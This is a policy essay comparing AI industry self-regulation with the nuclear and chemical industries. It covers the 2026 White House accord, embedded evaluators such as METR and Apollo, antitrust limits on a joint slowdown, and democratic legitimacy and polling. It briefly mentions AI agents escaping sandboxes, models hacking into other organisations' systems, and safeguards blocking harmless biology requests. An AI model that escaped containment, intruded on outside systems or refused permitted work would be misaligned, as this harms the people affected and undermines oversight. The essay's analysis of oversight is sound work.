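In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their plants. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Rees found that INPO differed from Responsible Care in several ways. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. INPO could also rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the agency its assessment of a member. Each time the agency then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

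The evidence for INPO's success is less direct than the evidence against Responsible Care. Serious nuclear accidents are too rare to count the way King and Lenox counted emissions, and the federal regulator was watching the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The two industries also differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which difference mattered most. King and Lenox only hypothesize that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to detect a failure and have no stake in hiding it.

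### Which conditions AI meets

King adds two further conditions in the Tuck article. Effective programmes face outside pressure, from campaigners or from the threat of government regulation, and they have a forum where members can revise the rules. AI companies have both. They have the Frontier Model Forum, and they change their frameworks often. The harder conditions are the ones that separated INPO from Responsible Care:

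| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small group of companies | No, about 160 members | Yes | Yes, if only frontier companies count |
| Limited competition | No | Yes | No |
| Outsiders who can check performance | For toxic emissions | Yes | Mostly by invitation |
| Real penalties for failure | Expulsion, which nobody used | Yes, through the regulator | Few |

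The small number of frontier AI companies should help, because a handful of companies can watch one another more easily than 1,500 can. They also share a reputation, and the break-in at Hugging Face damaged trust in other companies as well as OpenAI. Trade associations tend to write codes for industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe, as Jennifer Nash observes, and AI increasingly fits that description.

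But a shared reputation can lead companies to protect their image without reducing the harm they cause. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen, who all suffer directly if they overfish. A chemical company suffers from pollution mainly when the public blames the industry, so its trade association can protect members by changing public opinion while factories pollute as much as before. AI companies face the same temptation, since a long and impressive risk report may calm the public whether or not the model is safe.

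Limited competition is the condition the AI industry is furthest from meeting. A nuclear operator in the 1980s usually sold electricity to customers who couldn't buy it elsewhere, so it lost nothing by helping another operator run its reactor safely. An AI company that shares its best safety methods may help a rival release a better product.

Outside checks on AI companies are improving but still depend heavily on the companies themselves. King and Lenox could study chemical companies without their permission because federal law already required large plants to report their toxic emissions. They note that their study would have been almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no comparable public record. Someone who wants to know how often a company's agents escape from their sandboxes usually has to ask the company, and there is no standard unit for misalignment comparable to pounds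 of a toxic chemical.

Penalties are also weak. If METR finds a report inadequate, it can publish that finding, and the company may lose customers or staff because of the bad publicity. That gives METR roughly the power King and Lenox expected the press to have. INPO, by contrast, could go to a regulator that could close a plant. KSL reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. State laws and the White House's September accord with the companies may lead to compulsory audits, but Mother Jones says those requirements are taking shape slowly.

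By this comparison, frontier AI in late 2026 is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care than to the nuclear industry's INPO. Outsiders are better informed than they were when the chemical programme began, since METR has read the kind of documents that chemical companies' critics never saw. But AI companies compete more intensely than nuclear operators did, and a failure could do far more damage than a bad year of chemical emissions. The comparison gives little reason to expect companies to keep voluntary promises when doing so becomes expensive.

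### What private governance does well

The record still shows considerable advantages to private governance, most obviously speed. Anthropic published its scaling policy when few governments had rules for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A legislature would probably have spent months debating how much evidence was enough.

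Companies' staff also see a model's failures before officials do and can change a test as soon as it becomes too easy. If a law had required a particular test in 2023, companies might now have to run one that every model passes. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, aim to exceed the legal minimum, and follow one policy in countries with very different laws.

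Voluntary promises can outlast a change of government. President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the promises companies had made to Biden's White House. A company could go on keeping them, although it could also stop without anyone noticing.

Some companies have kept up practices that cost them money. In a reply to Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic's biological safeguards block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and that competitors use this to sell their own, more permissive models. He says the company spent months trying to reduce these errors and will keep the safeguards anyway. This is better evidence than a promise because Anthropic is already losing sales, though only Anthropic knows how many.

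The strongest argument for private governance may be that it gives lawmakers something to copy. Companies tried out safety frameworks before anyone required them and learned which parts were practical. Without that experience, governments would have had to guess what to require. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, now requires large frontier companies to publish a safety framework. Companies can also show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires one.

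This argument supports self-regulation as a first stage, so it doesn't justify stopping there. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking serious action when it has changed nothing, and that appearance could delay the laws that were supposed to follow. The 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues.

Laws that draw on companies' frameworks can have the same weaknesses. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A company therefore has a reason to write a framework that is hard to violate. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its scaling policy, and that the new framework contains nothing binding about models Anthropic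 uses internally. Amodei defends the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

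## What companies can agree among themselves

Under industry-wide self-regulation, competing companies set common rules, check that everyone follows them and deal with anyone who doesn't, without waiting for a law. Its main advantage over one company's promise is that a careful company has less reason to fear losing customers to rivals while it holds back.

Joint rules help a little with two other worries about companies acting alone. Companies that pool their test results know more than any one of them would, and a company will find it harder to quietly rewrite a promise to competitors who can inspect it than one on its own website. But six chief executives have no more right than one to decide what the public must accept. They will also agree only to as much care as is profitable for their companies as a group, so outsiders can still be harmed.

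An agreement can be useful even if one company refuses to join. In the five-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' race model, one team that insisted on complete safety lowered the chance of disaster only from 60% to 58%. If four teams do so and the fifth keeps its safety level at 0.4, the fifth wins half the time and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. The fifth team would do best to raise its safety level to 0.7, because it no longer needs to give up so much safety to win. It would then have a 35% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 10%.

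Such agreements are fragile unless the teams can detect cheating. By the same figures, if all five teams promise complete safety and one secretly lowers its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 35%.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. The companies' signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Musk of xAI, Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Trump published the document on Truth Social, his social network. It has two pages, one of them for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

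Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
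3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The second layer could fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues gave most of the safety frameworks they scored no points for internal audit. The ban on unintended hacking is also more specific than most corporate promises. It was timely because Anthropic had already reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

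The accord's weakness is that the chain of reports ends inside the company. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's sandboxes leak, and the board committee decides to delay the repair until after the next release. The accord sets no penalty for that decision, names no public authority the auditor could tell, and doesn't require anyone to publish the audit. Business Standard points out that it also sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signers did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

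The accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company can have all four layers and still train its next model as fast as it likes. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures. The companies have therefore agreed that each should govern itself, and roughly how, but not on anything that would stop a race.

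Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outside evaluators, and both linked the step to the accord. The accord doesn't require public reports, so progress at the other signers is harder to judge, and some may have acted without announcing it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In Amodei's proposal, embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An evaluator working in the company's building on a company laptop might be able to see what happens during a training run, which a competitor can't.

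A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous bets before the public has to pay for them. Anthropic admits that the comparison with banking is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Bank examiners can generally keep their findings confidential and still be effective, because the agency behind them can order the bank to change. AI evaluators have no such power and can only tell the public what they found, so their effectiveness depends heavily on the terms for publishing.

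Those terms were hard to settle. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic then became more open, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access.

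OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, are public enough to compare with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons |
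| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must hear of substantive talks with anyone else |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or separate proof |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

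Both evaluators can tell readers how redactions affected their work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

The rule about staff could matter most in practice. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless it finds the logs or OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, but readers will learn only that something is missing, not what it was. An honest company might want such a rule to keep rumours out of a technical report, but the rule would also make it easier for a company to hide problems.

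The other three arrangements at OpenAI are narrower still. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes all four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the main job embedded evaluators were supposed to do.

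Altman had promised ongoing, employee-like access in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, notes that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). That's a fair answer for a pilot, but six weeks or four months with approved colleagues is far less than Altman promised. Anthropic's terms are much closer to what Amodei proposed.

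Even investigators with good access can have more material than they can review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

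*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for security flaws, since an early report would help attackers, but the delay needs a deadline. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days, then publish whether or not it has acted.

The company still picks its evaluators. Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include financial independence, and METR takes no payment for its work. But Anthropic is also using the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. An evaluator with that much money at stake may find it hard to write a damaging report. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

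### Who would set the standards

An evaluator can report that a company broke its own rules, but someone has to decide whether those rules were good enough. Hassabis has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Google, which owns his company, has proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO). Musk has proposed that rival companies examine each other's models.

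| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that works like FINRA | Member companies, through fees | The body, under government supervision | The body, if it had FINRA's power to suspend members |
| FARO | The industry | The developer, which certifies its own model to FARO | No official with a general power to do so |
| Review by rivals | Rivals, by lending their staff | The developer, after hearing their findings | Nobody, unless companies gave one another a veto |

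FINRA has power because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, and a broker it expels can lose its business. A voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's rulebook, but a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that under FARO, a developer would certify any model "significantly more capable" than earlier models before releasing it. Established audit firms would carry out annual checks, at first mainly on whether the company had followed its own stated process. These checks would make broken promises easier to detect, but a company with a thin safety framework could still pass every year. Meta rejects review before release altogether, and Zuckerberg has argued that even a month's delay could lead the United States to lose its lead. A body that needed unanimous support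 from the industry would therefore have trouble starting.

Musk's idea has the best answer to the complaint that officials don't understand the technology, because engineers at a rival frontier company do. There is a precedent from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, but those models were already on sale. A reviewer who sees an unreleased model learns what a competitor can do and when it plans to launch, and can profit by delaying the launch with a false alarm. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race, letting teams see one another's capabilities also increases the danger. A neutral evaluator could avoid most of these problems by using engineers from several companies and passing on only its safety findings.

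FARO and Musk's plan also both concentrate on releases, so neither would necessarily have examined the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. Embedded evaluators and the accord's first layer are better designed on this point because both cover training.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

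They want a waiver because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including deals to fix prices or restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a pact to slow AI as a restriction on output. If the court put the pact in the automatic category, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it.

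A slowdown for safety can look just like one for profit, which is a reason for the rule even though it seems harsh. If two companies both delay their next model by six months, each can keep selling its old one without fear of losing customers to a better model from the other. They gain from this whether or not they spend the six months on alignment.

The Supreme Court has also rejected a safety argument of this kind. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, and defended it by saying that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court struck down the rule in 1978, holding that engineers couldn't justify an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

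Other forms of cooperation are much safer. Companies can share information about attacks, weaknesses in their models and defenses. In 2014 the federal antitrust agencies said that sharing similar technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Joint testing and joint safety research are also easier to defend if each company sets its own timetable, and a company can slow down on its own without anyone's permission. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the risk grows once companies discuss release dates, spending on training, or how capable their next models should be.

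Several current and former officials have used that last point to argue that the industry needs no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said AI firms don't have to coordinate to make safe products. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the antitrust division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier company that has a concrete concern.

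The officials are right about most of what the companies want to do. Embedded evaluators, for example, need no agreement between competitors. The officials are less convincing about pace. Kanter's advice that each company can be safe on its own assumes that none of them will lose much by it, and a company that would lose its market has good reason to doubt that. An agreement to share security flaws would not stop any company from rushing. An agreement on pace would do more to end a race than anything else in Amodei's plan, but it is also the most likely to break the law.

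Official guidance would help, and the Justice Department was reportedly considering some in September. *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral) reports that the government withdrew its old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. But guidance only tells companies what the agencies intend to do, and it can't stop a customer or a smaller competitor from suing for damages, which American antitrust law triples. Only Congress could grant a full exemption, and lawmakers have been wary of the request (PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). A law that set the same limit on the pace of AI development for every company would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another.

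### Rules that suit the leaders

If the companies got their exemption, they could use common safety rules to keep out smaller rivals, a form of regulatory capture. Such rules could protect the leading companies even if those companies intended no harm. For example, an audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% at a company with $200 million.

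Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) sees a commercial advantage in Amodei's offer to accept evaluators first and have governments require them of everyone else. A requirement that handicaps a company when it acts alone can become an advantage once its competitors must meet it too. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted the bans for moral reasons and bootleggers wanted the customers, and Il Foglio thinks Amodei has both motives.

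Aidan Gomez is the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company that sells mainly to businesses and governments. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies writing them, and he cites the history of credit ratings as a warning. In 1975 American regulators gave official status to three firms that rated bonds, without publishing how other firms could earn it. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later the list still had only three firms, and they went on to give their top grade to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

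Nadella wants more countries and academic fields to take part, so cheaper audits for small companies wouldn't address his concern. He isn't neutral either, since Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI. Cohere, whose safety framework scored lowest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, could also benefit from lighter rules, though that doesn't make Gomez wrong about credit ratings.

Responding to a similar charge in August, Amodei said the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down the frontier companies (Fortune (2026)). A rule that covers only the most capable models would spare a company like Cohere for now. But it would start to apply to a newcomer just as the newcomer caught up with the leaders, and whoever set the capability threshold would have a lot of influence over when that happened.

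The credit-rating story is a stronger argument for better rules than for no rules. Regulators could publish what an evaluator must do to qualify and let any organisation apply. They could also assign evaluators at random, as Anthropic itself has proposed, so that no company could choose a lenient one. A standards body would still need engineers from frontier companies, because few other people know how to test these models, but it wouldn't have to give them a majority. FINRA's board, for example, has more members from outside the securities industry than from within it.

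## Who has the right to decide, and the case for public debate

Imagine a company without the faults that make real ones hard to trust. It has no rivals, it never lies and its forecasts are always accurate. It has built a model that will give doctors a new treatment, and must decide when to release the model. Releasing it now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people. Two more years of safety work would cut that chance to 0.1%, but 4,500 patients a year would die waiting for the treatment.

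Waiting and releasing the model now lead to the same number of expected deaths, because waiting prevents an average of 9,000 deaths from the disaster but 9,000 patients die in the meantime. Better calculation can't help the company, because the choice depends on whether near-certain deaths among the sick are worse than a small chance of mass death among everyone. If the directors discuss this for a week and release the model, and nothing goes wrong, it isn't obvious that they have wronged anyone.

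The philosopher Richard Arneson would probably say they haven't. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that the best arrangement is the one that produces the best results. His view is less helpful to real companies, because outsiders can't tell in advance which of them will choose well, and can't remove the directors of one that gets worse.

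Philip Pettit would object even to a company that governed AI perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness lasts only as long as the master wants it to. People who depend on a company's good judgement for their safety are in a milder version of the same position.

### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best has the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), his reply to an expert who makes this inference is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing exactly what you should eat, for example, doesn't entitle a doctor to control your diet.

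Applied to the perfect company, the argument from authority goes like this:

1. Deciding how much danger other people must live with is a way of exercising power over them.
2. Such power needs a justification that those people could reasonably accept.
3. Skill and honesty are not enough, because people can reasonably refuse to obey someone just for being wise.
4. So the company has no right to make the decision alone.

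Estlund thinks competence matters. A coin toss would treat everyone equally, but it would be a bad way to decide a murder trial. He thinks democratic decisions have authority because people with very different outlooks can accept the procedure, and because it tends to do better than chance. He compares it to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is mistaken. Someone who knows that a jury wrongly acquitted a defendant still may not imprison the defendant themselves.

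The first premise seems too broad, because it would also count against a delivery firm, which endangers pedestrians every day without asking them. But the firm operates under speed limits and insurance rules that the pedestrians' representatives wrote and can change, and most pedestrians order parcels too. AI companies can reply that a free society lets people do what no law forbids without asking permission. That is a good defence of most products, but a much weaker one when the harm could be enormous and permanent, because there might be nothing left to protect by the time lawmakers reacted.

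The officials who approve medicines aren't elected either. They have the right to decide which side effects are acceptable because a legislature gave them the job and can take it away. So the perfect company lacks authorisation, which it could in principle get. If an accountable body had asked the same directors to make the same choice, most of Estlund's complaint would no longer apply.

### Who should have a say

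The usual democratic answer is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Robert Dahl called this the Principle of Affected Interests in *After the Revolution?* (1970). It explains why Hugging Face, and not just OpenAI's customers, had a claim to a say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

The principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them needs limits. Robert Nozick imagined four men who all propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will change their lives, but they don't get to vote on it. So people affected by someone else's decision have a claim to a say only when the decision wasn't that person's to make, as when it puts others' lives or property at risk.

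In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin identified a deeper problem with giving a say to everyone a decision affects. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in the group. When a company's directors consider a plan to sell a hacking model abroad, foreigners apparently have a claim to be consulted only if the directors approve it, since rejecting it wouldn't affect them. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly everyone in the world.

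In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey offer the more practical rule that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A farmer in Kenya and an engineer in San Francisco have an equal stake in decisions about a danger that could kill anyone, but Kenyans have a much larger stake than Californians in how a chatbot answers questions about Kenyan elections. Somebody would still have to measure the stakes, and the rule gives no obvious way to hear from children or people not yet born. But it shows why one worldwide vote would be a poor way to settle everything about AI.

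### What people outside the company know

Even if nobody had a right to be asked, involving the public could reveal problems that an AI company would miss. John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. A teacher, for example, sees what pupils stop doing for themselves once they have an AI model, which the company wouldn't learn from measuring whether the model solves algebra problems.

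Stephanie Stewart, who teaches junior-high science in Utah, uses AI to write assignments and is deeply worried about its effect on children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A developer could learn from both her use of AI and her worry about it. There are also people like her in office politics, local elections and trucking.

Such knowledge needs checking like any other. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped up their work, when it had slowed them down. People can report what has changed around them better than they can measure how much it has changed.

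Outsiders can contribute judgments about where AI should be used, as well as predictions. Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans open to AI that forecasts the weather or helps to develop medicines, but mostly against giving it a role in religion or matchmaking. People could reasonably oppose using a model for matchmaking even if a benchmark showed that it was excellent at it.

By itself, the argument from knowledge only supports consulting people outside the company. A company could interview thousands of teachers and then do as it liked. Under the argument from authority, someone outside the company must be able to block its decisions.

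### Altman's "bad things"

In a Politico interview published on 4 October 2026, Sam Altman said "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. He was explaining how OpenAI's view of AI rules differs from Anthropic's. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would refuse a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams if it meant severely restricting access to AI, because he expects people to do vastly more good than harm with it. He would accept "bounded risks" but not catastrophic ones.

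Much of this is hard to dispute. Every country that allows cars accepts some road deaths, and a model that could never help a scammer write an email probably couldn't help anyone write one. According to The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*, Altman also called it unacceptable for "a single lab in San Francisco" to hold the technology and hand out its benefits, which is close to Estlund's complaint.

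But his remark combines a forecast with a judgement about fairness. Suppose a new model is worth $100 to each of 10 million users, and helps criminals take $50,000 from each of 1,000 other people. The gains are $1 billion and the losses $50 million, a ratio of 20 to 1. Nobody can work out from that ratio whether the users owe the victims anything. A charge of $5 per user would repay every victim in full, but whether to impose it is a question about fairness, and running an AI company doesn't make anyone an expert on fairness.

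Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the bad things Sam Altman had referred to included lost jobs, mass surveillance or extinction. Asking about extinction was unfair, since Altman had ruled out catastrophic risks. The pollster Adam Carlson's complaint that Altman hadn't specified what he meant (Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026)) is fairer, but Altman could fix that by publishing a list. A list wouldn't answer the objection from JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, that Altman shouldn't be deciding for humanity what it has to accept (Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*).

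Altman is free to give his opinion, as anybody is, but OpenAI acts on that opinion whenever it decides how strict a model's safeguards should be, and a victim who has never used ChatGPT has no chance to refuse. Without a law, each company also decides for itself where bounded risks end and catastrophic ones begin.

### Is the public fit to decide?

Jason Brennan thinks most voters aren't competent to make political decisions. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that a single vote almost never changes a result, so people have little reason to learn about politics and many treat it like a team sport. He thinks people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them by an incompetent group, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. AI looks like a bad subject for such voters to decide, because few of them could explain how a company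 trains a model.

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how much the reliability of a majority vote depends on the voters' competence. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. The theorem assumes that people judge independently and that the question has a correct answer, but people who read the same posts about AI don't judge independently.

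But Brennan's argument doesn't give the company the right to decide. He agrees with Estlund that expertise doesn't entitle anyone to rule others, and claims only that incompetence should disqualify people. His standard also applies to company directors, and it forbids decisions made in bad faith as well as incompetent ones. Directors who know a lot about training models may know very little about schools or Kenyan elections.

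Thomas Christiano suggests dividing the work, with citizens choosing the aims and experts finding the means. The public might decide that no AI system may impose more than a certain risk of death on people who don't use it, and engineers would work out how to comply. The two jobs overlap, because people can't choose a sensible limit without some idea of what they would give up by imposing it. But they can learn that in a few days, without learning to train a model.

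Speed is a harder problem, because models improve every few months and a national debate can take years. Amodei treats this as a reason to slow AI down, but that doesn't help if nobody can agree to do it. A better reply is that the public needn't debate every release. Legislatures set the general rules for medicines and leave each drug to a regulator, and they could do the same for AI. In an emergency, such as a large group of AI agents running uncontrolled on the internet, whoever can stop it should do so and explain afterwards.

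Companies and campaigners can also manipulate opinion, and AI could make that cheaper. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is a reason to worry about a public debate that takes place mainly through the companies' own chatbots, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the companies, because they could then decide without persuading anyone.

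Buying shows only what a product is worth to the buyer. This answers the last objection, that people already decide by choosing what to buy and use. In October 2026, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of respondents held both views. The views are compatible, as someone may use AI at work because colleagues do and still wish everyone had less of it.

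*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Five polls have asked Americans how fast AI should develop, in quite different words. The Los Angeles Times reported one by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) offered similar answers, plus "not sure". Politico asked 2,064 adults online about a pause, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between caution and speed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American companies should do. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned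 About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports a sample of 1,202 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 points.

| Poll | Choice offered | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew, February 2026 | Similar, plus "not sure" | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
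| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or carry on | 48% pause, 31% carry on, 22% don't know |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |

Speed was not more popular than caution in any of these polls, even when the question mentioned China. How much caution people want is less certain. Just under half supported a pause in Politico's poll, while 77% chose either stopping or slowing down in Quinnipiac's. Many people who think AI is moving too fast evidently want it to slow down without stopping.

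Wording matters even more for extinction. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. In the ABC poll, people rated the risk of extinction, and 33% called it high. Both results can be accurate, since people can worry about something they think is unlikely. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes and found that many people choose a middle option when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's recent survey. All five surveys still had more negative answers than positive ones.

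Roser left out polls that recruit from panels anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

About three-quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the people running AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The question about standards included one drawback, which makes the answer more informative, but it left out others, such as higher prices. More people feared harm from humans using AI (52%) than from AI agents acting on their own (33%), so the public's priorities differ somewhat from Amodei's.

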